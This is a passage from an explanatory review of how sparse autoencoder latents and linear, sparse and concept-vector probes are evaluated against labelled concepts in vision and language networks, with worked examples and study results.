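Subtraction also narrows the range of scores for common concepts. If the always-firing latent is the baseline, a perfect latent scores 0.25 for "animal" and 0.43 for "dog". Dividing by the largest possible improvement would put concepts on the same scale. Dictionary 1 would then score 1 for "animal", and dictionary 2's best latent would score (0.8 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.2, which better reflects that dictionary 2 has no "animal" latent.

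Another solution is to choose latents on one set of inputs and score them on another, since a lucky match is unlikely to recur. In the board-game study, SAEs with 8,192 latents had better coverage than those with 4,096, though L0 and loss recovered did not distinguish them. Lucky matches could explain some of the difference in coverage, but board reconstruction also improved. Karvonen and colleagues scored reconstruction on games they had not used to choose the latents, so the larger SAEs probably represented the board better.

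### Results for birds and everyday scenes

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on image vectors from two vision networks, CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents. They compared Matryoshka, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The TopK SAEs had 32 active latents per image. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of images, so the number of active latents can vary from one image to another. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

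Groups of up to three latents matched the labels better than single latents in every design, on both CUB and COCO. F₀.₅ was generally the best metric for choosing them. The advantage was larger for DINOv2 than for CLIP on CUB, where single latents scored low at every size.

Larger dictionaries did not always score higher. With CLIP on CUB, the corrected score peaked at 512 latents for BatchTopK and 256 for Matryoshka, then declined. TopK improved up to 2,048 latents, while JumpReLU dipped at 256 and then rose through 4,096 latents. With DINOv2, BatchTopK and Matryoshka peaked at the same sizes as with CLIP.

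The declines may be due to CUB's small size. The same two designs also reconstructed unseen bird photographs less accurately as their dictionaries grew, which Klotz and colleagues interpret as overfitting. On COCO, larger dictionaries improved reconstruction, and matching scores for BatchTopK and Matryoshka held steady or kept rising. The best dictionary size for CUB is therefore a poor guide for an SAE trained on much more data.

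Scores were higher on COCO than on CUB. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to COCO having fewer concepts, which are also easier to tell apart. A dictionary is more likely to have separate latents for giraffes and umbrellas than for orange upperparts and orange underparts. Three of the four images that most strongly activated the latents matched to "orange upperparts" showed birds whose orange plumage was on the underside.

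They also trained a linear probe for each attribute on the original image vectors, to estimate how well any method could do. Every SAE scored well below these probes on CUB, so the vectors contain information about the attributes that neither single latents nor groups of three recover. As with the chess model, this gap is due at least partly to the dictionaries, and not only to the network or the labels.

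A latent can match an annotated concept well but represent a different one. For example, one latent was matched to "sports ball". The four images that activated it most strongly all related to tennis, but one contained no visible ball, so the latent may respond to tennis scenes in general. Klotz and colleagues test for such mistakes with edited images.

### A control with untrained SAEs

A useful measure of interpretability should at least score trained SAEs higher than untrained ones. Klotz and colleagues tested several measures on their trained CLIP SAEs, an untrained TopK SAE and random activations. They left the chance correction out of the matching scores because corrected scores would already include this comparison.

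| Measure | Trained SAEs compared with the controls |
|---|---|
| Matching score, single latents or groups | Clearly higher on both datasets |
| Monosemanticity score | Little difference on either dataset |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | Little difference on CUB, higher on COCO |
| CKNNA | Higher than random activations, lower than the untrained SAE |

The Feature Monosemanticity Score uses a predictor trained to relate latents to labelled attributes, so using labels does not guarantee that a measure will pass. CKNNA is probably higher for the untrained SAE because random projections tend to preserve which inputs are close together.

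The monosemanticity score was at some disadvantage because it was designed for single latents, not whole dictionaries. Klotz and colleagues averaged it over all latents, assuming that a more interpretable SAE would have a higher average. A few excellent latents could have little effect on that average, whereas matching picks out the best latent for each concept. Passing the control is also only a minimum requirement, because a measure that separates trained SAEs from random ones might still rank two trained SAEs in the wrong order.

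### What binarising leaves out

Treating a latent as firing whenever its activation is above zero ignores how strong the activation is. Suppose a latent activates with strength 2 on the 40 dogs and strength 1 on the 20 other animals. With a threshold of zero, its F1 is 1 for "animal" and 0.8 for "dog". With a threshold of 1.5, its F1 for "dog" is also 1. A method that can set a separate threshold for each concept would match this latent exactly to both concepts, whereas binary matching matches it exactly only to "animal".

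Klotz and colleagues consider this an advantage of their method, because they think a latent whose strength distinguishes several concepts has not separated them properly and should score lower. This is reasonable if the goal is one latent per concept, but it is part of their definition of interpretability, and their experiments could not confirm it. A person could easily learn to read the latent in this example.

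They also compared FBMP with a version of matching pursuit that uses the original activation strengths. On COCO, this version was competitive for small and medium dictionaries, but FBMP was better for the largest. On CUB, it barely improved on an untrained SAE, and did worse than the untrained SAE when matching single latents. But the comparison is scored by the F1 of binary firings, which FBMP is designed to raise and the alternative is not. It therefore shows that strengths don't help to find latents whose binary firings match the annotations, but is weaker evidence about how much information the strengths carry.

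A threshold of zero could also make a good latent look imprecise if the SAE's design allows many weak activations. Trying several thresholds, as in the board-game study, would reveal this. Zero is a stricter threshold for a TopK SAE, which has already set all but the 32 largest latents to zero. Goldberg and colleagues found that concept detection got worse when they included activations below the top 5 to 10% of those on patches or words labelled with the concept. Their directions mostly came from labelled data rather than SAEs, so the best threshold for a latent may be different.

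## Linear probes and what they show

Klotz and colleagues used linear probes to estimate how much of each bird attribute their SAEs could have found. A probe is trained on the labels to combine all of a layer's activations into one score, so it can detect a concept that is spread over hundreds of neurons, even if no single unit matches it.

### How to train a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. For a yes-or-no concept, the procedure is:

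1. Freeze the network, so that training the probe can't change it.
2. Run labelled inputs through the network and store one layer's activation vector x for each input.
3. Set some of the inputs aside for testing.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the labels of the remaining inputs.
5. Measure how well it predicts the labels of the test inputs.

The logistic regression has a weight for each activation, collected in a vector w, and a bias b. Its estimate of the probability that the concept is present is

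p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Training chooses w and b to minimize

−Σ [y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for inputs with the label and 0 for the others. The last term, called regularisation, keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with more weights than training inputs can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Alain and Bengio warn that this would make the measurements meaningless. Some layers have millions of activations, so they used a random subset or averaged each channel over the image.

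Researchers keep the probe linear mainly because a more powerful one could compute the features itself instead of reading what the network has computed. No layer can add information about the input that the layer before it lacked, so a probe of unlimited power would do at least as well on the raw pixels as on any later layer. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same image printed as hexadecimal code. Both contain the same information, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. A linear probe measures whether the information is in a form that a simple readout can use. A classifier's last layer is a linear readout, so the layers before it have to put the information in this form. Fitting a linear probe is also a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

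Alain and Bengio trained probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the class of each image. The probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Later blocks have more channels, which give the probes more inputs, but the error also fell between blocks with the same number of channels.

### What a good score proves

If a layer linearly represents striped bellies, a probe should be able to identify them in photographs that were not used to train it. If the probe does no better than chance, that is evidence against the claim that the layer represents them. This makes a probe a stronger test than proxy measures such as L0 and explained variance. No value of either could contradict the claim, because neither measures anything specific to striped bellies.

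A good probe score shows only that the label is linearly decodable from the probed layer on inputs like those in the test set. The result could change with a different layer, set of photographs or labelling method. The score doesn't show that the network computed the concept, uses it, or represents it in any single unit.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe can do well by memorising. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe for parts of speech could learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb". It would then need only the word's identity, and no information about the word's role in the sentence.

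Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They used ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the sentence around it, and trained probes to assign one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on these labels only by recognising each word and remembering its label. They define

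Selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

A linear probe was right on 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the control labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The more powerful probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

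Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe, though *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability for AI safety, still presents it as the check on high probe accuracy. When Hewitt and Liang moved the same linear probe from ELMo's first layer to its second, its accuracy fell from 97.2% to 96.6%, while its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar effect: accuracy on control labels drops substantially when the probes are applied to a network with random weights. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the representation makes inputs easy to recognise.

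The control task may also be too different from the real one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, which would fail on real language.

Some real labels have the structure of a control task. For example, Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a bird species the same attributes. Training a probe on labels assigned at random to each species would show how much of an attribute probe's accuracy could come from recognising the species.

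### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is to learn the labels from the activations. Imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the first block of labels without any help. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after every block until the receiver has all the labels. The total number of bits is

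L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. A label costs little if the probe gave it a high probability.

Suppose the sender has to transmit "dog" or "not dog" for 100 images. The first 10 labels take 10 bits. If a probe trained on them gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each of the other 90, those take 0.15 bits each, and the total is about 24 bits. Random labels would need about 100 bits, because the first 10 wouldn't help the probe predict the rest.

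Voita and Titov applied this to the ELMo tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. The word vectors in the table are ELMo's starting vectors, which don't depend on the sentence.

| Activations | Labels | Accuracy | Code length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | Real | 93.7% | 173 |
| Word vectors | Control | 96.3% | 302 |
| First layer | Real | 97.5% | 96 |
| First layer | Control | 91.9% | 515 |

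On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels took far more bits to encode. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random labels in eight, while the code was always shorter for the real ones. Code length therefore depends less on the choice of probe than accuracy does, although it still grows with the size of the dataset and is hard to compare between tasks.

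### What the input already gives away

A label may be easy to decode from a network's activations because it is easy to decode from the input, regardless of what the network has learned. The usual controls are a probe on the raw input and a probe on a network with random weights. Alain and Bengio found that random layers can make a label much easier to decode. In an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% on the input to 2% on later layers.

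The raw-input control also needs care. Alain and Bengio report 99% error for a probe on ResNet-50's input, but they averaged each channel over the image, which would leave the probe only the average amounts of red, green and blue. A probe on all the pixels would be a fairer comparison.

Voita and Titov tested a version of ELMo with its trained word vectors but random weights in the layers above. On a second part-of-speech dataset, accuracy was 91.3% from the word vectors, 95.7% from the random layers and 97.8% from the trained first layer. The random layers provided about two thirds of the trained layer's improvement over the word vectors. They mix in information from neighbouring words, which helps even without training.

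Code length separates the trained network (192,000 bits) from the random one (294,000 bits) more clearly. The word vectors need 462,000 bits, so the random network still achieves 62% of the trained network's saving over them. Voita and Titov emphasise the compression ratio, which divides the length of an uncompressed code by this code length and makes the trained network's advantage look larger. How much training seems to contribute therefore depends on whether code lengths are compared in bits or as ratios.

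A probe's strong result on a random network undermines the claim that the trained network learned to represent the concept. It doesn't show that the concept is absent from the trained network, because the label can be decoded from both.

### Reading a concept's usual companion

A probe may detect something that merely tends to accompany the concept. Suppose a network gives every animal the same activation vector. In a set of 100 images with 40 dogs, 20 other animals and 40 images without animals, the best "dog" probe would fire on all 60 animals, with an accuracy of 80% and an F1 of 0.80. On a test set of 20 dogs and 20 other animals, its accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

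The remedy is to test on inputs where the concept and the properties that usually accompany it don't vary together. For both latents and probes, researchers can sometimes do this by matching, which means comparing only inputs that are similar in those properties. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues matched events to test a latent that separated bright, clean neutrino events from dim ones dominated by flagged pulses. Its AUROC, the chance that a random event of the first kind activates the latent more strongly than a random event of the second kind, was 0.91 before matching. It fell to 0.79 when they compared only events with similar brightness, pulse counts and neutrino directions. For another latent for clean events, matching raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.84, so the accompanying properties can also hide how well a latent tracks a concept.

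Matching controls only for the co-occurring concepts that the researcher has thought of and measured. It also leaves fewer inputs, and none at all if the probed concept and the matched one always occur together.

### Using the direction to test sensitivity

Even when a probe detects the right concept, it doesn't show that the network uses that concept, as Huang and Chang's shape-counting network demonstrated. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which uses the probe's direction to test the network's output.

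To test whether stripes matter to a classifier's decision that an image shows a zebra, a researcher collects images of striped things and random images, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept activation vector v is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1. If h(x) is the network's score for "zebra" when a layer's activations are x, the sensitivity to stripes is

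S = ∇h(x)·v

S is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move in the direction of v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S is positive. If 90 of 100 zebra images have a positive S, the TCAV score is 0.9.

Even a set of random images would produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random comparison images. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In widely used classifiers, they found that stripes mattered for predicting zebras and red for predicting fire engines.

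The method also has the problem of companions. In the example of 100 images, dogs have the activation vector a + d, other animals have a, and the remaining images have zero. Suppose the network's score for "dog" is 3 times the activation along d, so the "animal" direction a has no effect on it. With strong regularisation, a classifier trained to separate animals from the other images finds a direction close to 0.83a + 0.55d, the direction of the difference between the two groups' averages. It includes d because most of the animals are dogs. The sensitivity for every image is three times the d component, or about 1.66, so "animal" gets a TCAV score of 1.

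Weaker regularisation would bring the direction closer to a and reduce the sensitivity. But the score would stay at 1 as long as the direction kept any component along d, because the score depends only on the sign of S. Training on the 20 other animals and the 40 images without animals would make the direction exactly a, and the score would fall to zero. Kim and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for related concepts, such as training directly on brown hair against black hair.

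TCAV also measures only the effect of a very small change to the activations. To test a larger change, researchers can erase the concept's direction and check whether the model's output gets worse.

### New combinations of concepts

A probe can pass all these checks and still fail when familiar concepts first occur together. Superposition makes this more likely. Take the two neurons that represent Korean text, web requests and citations with the directions (0.5, 0.87), (0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). Suppose some training passages contain Korean, either alone or with a web request, and the rest contain web requests, citations, both or neither. Each concept has a strength of 1 when present.

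The linear probe that leaves the widest gap between the two groups has the direction (0.87, 0.5) and a cut-off of 0.43. The Korean passages all score 0.87 and the others score 0 or less, so the probe classifies them all correctly. But a passage with Korean and citations has the vector (−0.5, 0.87) and scores 0, so the probe fails to detect the Korean. A probe along the Korean direction would have detected it, but nothing in the training data favoured that probe.

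Better training data can't always help a linear probe. Suppose Korean has a strength of 0.4 in two passages, one with a citation of strength 1 and the other with a web request of strength 1. Suppose also that the average of their activation vectors equals the vector of a third passage, which has a faint citation, a faint web request and no Korean. A linear probe's score for the average of two vectors is the average of its scores for each, so a probe that detects Korean in the first two passages must also detect it in the third. No linear probe can therefore classify all three passages correctly for Korean, even though each concept has its own direction.

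In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe this as the difference between representing concepts linearly and being able to recover them linearly. They give the example of a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. Recovering them would take about 920 dimensions with a suitable non-linear method and about 20,000 with a linear one, while a typical language-model layer has 4,096. These figures leave out constant factors, so they indicate only the size of the gap.

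The experiments used synthetic activations made from known variables, with more variables than dimensions. The label recorded whether the first variable was above 0.5. That variable appeared only alongside variables from the first half of the list in training, and only alongside variables from the second half in the test on new combinations.

The researchers' alternative to a probe on the activations is sparse coding. For each activation vector y, an algorithm searches for the strengths h that minimize ½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where the columns of W are the dictionary's directions and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the strengths' absolute values. An SAE's encoder instead estimates the strengths in one step, using weights fitted to the training data. They then trained the same kind of classifier on the strengths from each method.

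With the true dictionary, sparse coding had an accuracy of about 0.97 on new combinations, so the problem was solvable. With a learned dictionary and up to 500 variables, it scored 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe on the activations. In a separate test with 100 variables and at least 1,000 training examples, sparse coding scored 0.88 and the linear probe 0.68. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over the activations.

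The SAEs failed mainly because they had learned the wrong directions. Replacing an SAE's encoder with the search algorithm while keeping its dictionary made little difference. Learning the dictionary was also the weak point of sparse coding, the proposed alternative. With 5,000 variables, neither method found the right directions, and sparse coding fell behind the linear probe on new combinations.

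Some of the probe's loss may also come from the label being more common in the test examples than in the training examples, because the first variable was active in every test example but only some of the training examples. This change alone could make a probe's cut-off wrong.

The evidence from real language models doesn't yet support the advice in the title. On eight text-classification datasets, sparse coding beat the linear probe by an average of 0.17 percentage points for both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. These tests didn't hold out any combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark for natural text does. The synthetic results are a good reason to build one, and not to assume that a probe's accuracy will carry over to unfamiliar combinations.

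### Concepts that are not single directions

A concept may also need more than one direction. For example, a curve in an image can have any orientation, and a network could represent these orientations as points on a circle. The circle is a manifold, a set of points that may be curved but has few dimensions of its own.

Suppose a curve at angle θ has the activation vector (cos θ, sin θ), and an image with no curve has the vector (0, 0). A linear probe can detect curves within a limited range of angles, because a straight line can cut off any arc of the circle. But no linear probe can separate all curves from no curve, because the "no curve" vector lies midway between opposite points on the circle. The best linear probe detects just under half of the curves with no false detections, for a balanced accuracy of almost 0.75. The length of the vector would separate the two cases perfectly. In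 a real network, the circle might not be centred on the "no curve" vector, and a linear probe could then do better.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) propose block-sparse featurizers for such concepts. These resemble SAEs, but each concept gets a block of several directions instead of one. For each input, the method keeps only a few blocks. Most versions keep those with the largest lengths √(z₁² + z₂² + …), where z₁, z₂ and so on are the strengths of the directions within a block. The length shows whether the concept is present, and the individual strengths show which version, such as a curve at a particular orientation.

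The first test of the method used synthetic sums of known manifolds, including circles and spheres. The best-matching block reproduced 93 to 97% of the variance of each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. Part of this gap follows from the test's design, because a single direction can reproduce at most half of the variance of points spread evenly around a circle, so an SAE has to divide the circle among several latents.

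On the vision network DINOv3, blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did, and the concepts they captured typically had two to four dimensions. In InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found that the curve-detecting neurons all read from one continuous curve manifold. Each of those neurons could score well on a matching test for its own range of orientations, and the test could still fail to show that they share a manifold. This evidence is less direct than the synthetic test because nobody knows the true manifolds in a trained network.

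A failed linear probe doesn't show that a concept is absent. The layer may lack the information, or it may encode it on a curved manifold or in heavy superposition. The labels may also be poor, or the probe may have read the wrong patch or word. Karvonen and colleagues' probes for forks and pins in chess scored low, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

If a linear probe fails, a sensible next step is to train a small non-linear probe. If the non-linear probe does much better and also has high selectivity, the layer probably encodes the concept non-linearly. If it fails too, with good labels and plenty of data, there is stronger evidence that the concept is absent. Either way, the linear probe's failure is evidence against the more specific claim that the layer has a single direction for the concept.

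### Testing the representation, not its units

A probe on the full activations can't show whether the concept has its own unit. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of an AlexNet layer, the layer lost most of its detectors. The same rotation would leave a linear probe's accuracy unchanged, because the probe's weights can rotate with the activations without changing the penalty ‖w‖².

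For the same reason, a probe can't distinguish between the two dictionaries for the 100 images. Both describe the same activations, so a researcher would train the same probe in each case. With w = a and b = −0.5, the score w·x + b is 0.5 for all 60 animals and −0.5 for the other images. The probe classifies every image correctly, even though dictionary 2 has no "animal" latent.

In the neutrino network, a linear probe on the activations predicted the error in the network's direction estimate with an AUROC of 0.925, but none of the dictionary's 1,024 latents met Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues' criteria for representing that error. The activations therefore contained information about the error that the dictionary had not isolated.

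Training the probe on the latents instead of the activations isn't enough to reveal the problem. In dictionary 2, the sum of the two latents is 1.41 for dogs, 1 for other animals and 0 for the remaining images, so a linear probe on both latents again identifies every animal. To expose the missing latent, a researcher has to limit how many latents the probe uses, as a k-sparse probe does.

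## Sparse probes and supervised baselines

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that can use only k units, so it tests the units themselves. If a probe with k = 1 reliably detects French text, one unit must track French text closely.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) proposed sparse probing in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* and used it on neurons. They searched seven language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 properties of text, such as the natural or programming language it was written in. In the early layers, combinations of polysemantic neurons represented many of these properties. In the middle layers, some properties, such as being Python code, seemed to have a dedicated neuron. Researchers now also use sparse probing on SAE latents.

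### Finding the best k units

The usual procedure is:

1. Run labelled inputs through the network and the SAE, and store the activation of every latent.
2. For each latent, compute the absolute difference between its average activation on inputs with the concept and on inputs without it.
3. Keep the k latents with the largest differences.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those k latents.
5. Measure how well it predicts the labels of other inputs.

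In the example of 100 images, dictionary 1's "animal" latent has an average activation of 1 on the 60 animals and 0 on the other images, for a difference of 1. The "dog" latent fires on 40 of the 60 animals, so its difference is 0.67. With k = 1, a probe for "animal" therefore uses the "animal" latent and classifies every image correctly. In dictionary 2, the latent for dogs has a difference of 0.94, and the latent for other animals has a difference of 0.33. With k = 1, the probe therefore uses the latent for dogs and misses the 20 other animals, so its accuracy is 80%. With k = 2, the accuracy is 100% for both dictionaries.

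Ranking by average activation can miss the best latent because it favours strong activations. Suppose one latent fires with strength 1 on all 60 animals and another with strength 5 on 20 of them. The stronger latent has a difference of 1.67 and ranks first, although a probe on it would be right on only 60 of the 100 images. Each latent is also ranked separately, so the top two may fire on the same images when a different pair would cover more.

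The exact alternative is to find the group of k units whose probe has the lowest loss:

minimize Σ loss(y, w·f + b) + λ‖w‖², with at most k non-zero weights in w

Here f is the vector of unit activations for an input and y is its label. Trying every group is impractical, since a dictionary of 4,096 latents contains nearly 10 quadrillion groups of five. Gurnee and colleagues use a cutting-plane algorithm, which fits a probe to one group and uses the result to calculate a lower bound on the loss of every other group. It then fits a probe to the group with the lowest bound, which tightens the bounds. The search stops when no remaining group could beat the best one found so far. This method, optimal sparse probing, is feasible only for small k. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first discarded all but the neurons with the largest differences in average activation, so the chosen group is optimal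 only among the neurons that remained.

For larger k, they used adaptive thresholding, which trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, and repeats until k are left. The simple ranking performed about as well as the more complex methods, which is one reason Karvonen and colleagues chose it for SAEBench. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) also uses it.

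### What the gap between small and large k measures

A probe on all the latents shows how much linearly readable information about a concept the dictionary contains, and a probe on the best single latent shows how much of it one unit carries. The gap between their scores measures how far the dictionary spreads the concept over several units. For "animal", the gap is zero in dictionary 1 and 20 percentage points in dictionary 2. Comparing the probe on all the latents with a probe on the original activations shows how much readable information the SAE lost.

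Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues made both comparisons for several properties of neutrino events. The table gives R², the share of a property's variation that each probe predicted on new events. The last column gives the number of latents a probe needed to reach 90% of the R² of a probe using all 1,024. These latent counts are upper bounds, because the greedy selection method may have missed smaller groups.

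| Property | All 256 activations | All 1,024 latents | Best single latent | Latents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
| Vertical extent | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |
| Linearity | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |
| Concentration of charge | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |

The dictionary retained almost all the information a linear probe could recover about the first three properties, but it spread each one over dozens or hundreds of latents. It also lost some information about how concentrated the charge was. A low score for a single latent isn't necessarily a defect, because these properties are continuous. A dictionary might reasonably have different latents for short and tall events, and then no single latent would predict height well.

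Precision and recall can help explain why a one-unit probe for a yes-or-no concept does badly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that high precision with low recall may mean the unit represents something more specific than the concept. For example, the probe on Dictionary 2's dog latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67 for "animal". Low precision with high recall suggests that the unit is polysemantic or represents something more general.

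The result also depends on which inputs the researcher includes. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the other inputs are random words, a unit that responds to people in general will score well, because few random words refer to people. If all the inputs are people's names, a unit that responds to anything political will score well. In the example of 100 images, leaving out the 20 other animals would raise dictionary 2's one-latent accuracy for "animal" to 100%, and the gap that reveals the missing latent would disappear.

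Some researchers fix a target accuracy instead of k. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, looks for the smallest number of latents, up to 64, whose probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all latents. By this rule, "animal" needs one latent in dictionary 1 and two in dictionary 2. But the rule is too lenient for rare concepts. If only 4% of inputs contain a concept, a probe that never detects it is 96% accurate and passes.

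### SAEBench

SAEBench evaluates SAEs with eight metrics in four groups, and sparse probing is one of the eight. Karvonen and colleagues released the benchmark because they thought no single metric could capture an SAE's quality.

| Group | Metrics | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | Sparse probing, feature absorption | Whether single latents match labelled concepts |
| Interpretability | Automated explanation score | Whether a language model can predict from a description when a latent fires |
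| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How well the network works with reconstructed activations |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation, RAVEL | Whether changing the latents for one concept leaves others alone |

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 of roughly 20 to 1,000. Among the Gemma SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200, the Matryoshka SAEs had slightly worse reconstruction but did best on five of the eight metrics: sparse probing, absorption and all the disentanglement metrics except unlearning.

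The nested training of Matryoshka SAEs probably explains this. The first few latents must reconstruct the activations as well as they can without the rest, and so must each successively larger group. Suppose the smallest group had a single latent. Its lowest possible squared error, summed over the 100 images, would be about 8.8 if the latent fired on all 60 animals and 20 if it fired only on the dogs. Nested training therefore favours a latent that fires on every animal, whereas an ordinary sparsity penalty favours dictionary 2.

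Dictionary size had a similar effect. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and explanation scores generally improved, but absorption got worse, only slightly for Matryoshka and more for every other design. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have concluded that larger dictionaries were better.

ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the best scores for single-latent probing, ahead of Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs were better at removing spurious correlations, but not on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts only weakly.

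The sparse-probing metric separates SAE designs poorly. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, including professions in biographies, product reviews and the topics of news articles. Each task has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples, and probes use k = 1, 2 or 5 latents. Scores fell within a narrow range across designs, dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity. All the SAEs clearly beat the 0.65 scored by probes on the same number of coordinates of the original activations. That baseline is easy to beat because the activations came from the residual stream, the running sum of the outputs of earlier layers, and concepts have no particular reason to line up with its coordinates, as Gurnee and colleagues explain. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) made a harder comparison and found that SAEs with some weights frozen at random values came within 3 to 8% of trained SAEs when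 probes could use five latents.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Comparison with probes on the full activations is a more demanding test. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that if latents correspond to concepts, they should make concepts easier to learn from poor data. Picking out a few relevant latents should take fewer examples than fitting thousands of weights.

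The study used 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with tasks such as recognising basketball players' names and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents, from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression and a small neural network, trained on the same layer's activations. Every probe used the activations at the last token of the text and was scored by AUROC.

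Choosing the best of many SAE probes by test score would favour them unfairly. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imagined a practitioner who tries every method on validation data and deploys the one that scores best. They compared this practitioner's test score with and without SAE probes among the options, and called the procedure a "quiver of arrows". This procedure doesn't work when the validation data are unlike the test data, so for noisy labels and shifted inputs they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

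| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | The practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement from SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95% of examples with the concept | No average improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No improvement over logistic regression |
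| Covariate shift | Test inputs altered in 8 datasets, for example by translation | Logistic regression generally did better |

These probes could combine up to 128 latents, so they can't have failed to improve on the baselines only because concepts lacked a latent of their own. The result for scarce data is the most damaging, because supervised methods get the least help from labels there. But scarcity also makes it hard to pick the right latents. With two examples that have the concept and two that don't, a latent that fires at random on 1% of inputs has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on both examples with the concept and neither without it. A dictionary of a million latents would have about 100 such latents by chance.

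In the covariate-shift tests, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. A person reading its description, "mentions of living rooms", would have expected it to work in both languages.

Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why earlier work by Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. That work used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, instead of its activation at the last token. With last-token activations, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Using the highest activation raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline probe that learned which tokens to attend to, the SAE win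 rate fell to 8.7%, so most of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

In one case, learning without labels did seem to help. About 25% of the labels in a grammar dataset disagreed with the majority vote of three language models. On those examples, a single latent that fired on ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than a 128-latent probe did, and logistic regression did worst. The 128-latent probe and logistic regression had both learned from the faulty labels, so they probably reproduced some of the errors. Logistic regression could still reveal the labelling problem. All three methods had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the latent must have been worse than the others on the examples with correct labels.

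Newer designs have not changed these results much. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beat the available SAEs on SAEBench's probing tasks but improved on them only marginally across the 113 datasets. A gain in sparse probing on one collection of concepts may therefore not carry over to another.

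### Dictionaries computed from labels

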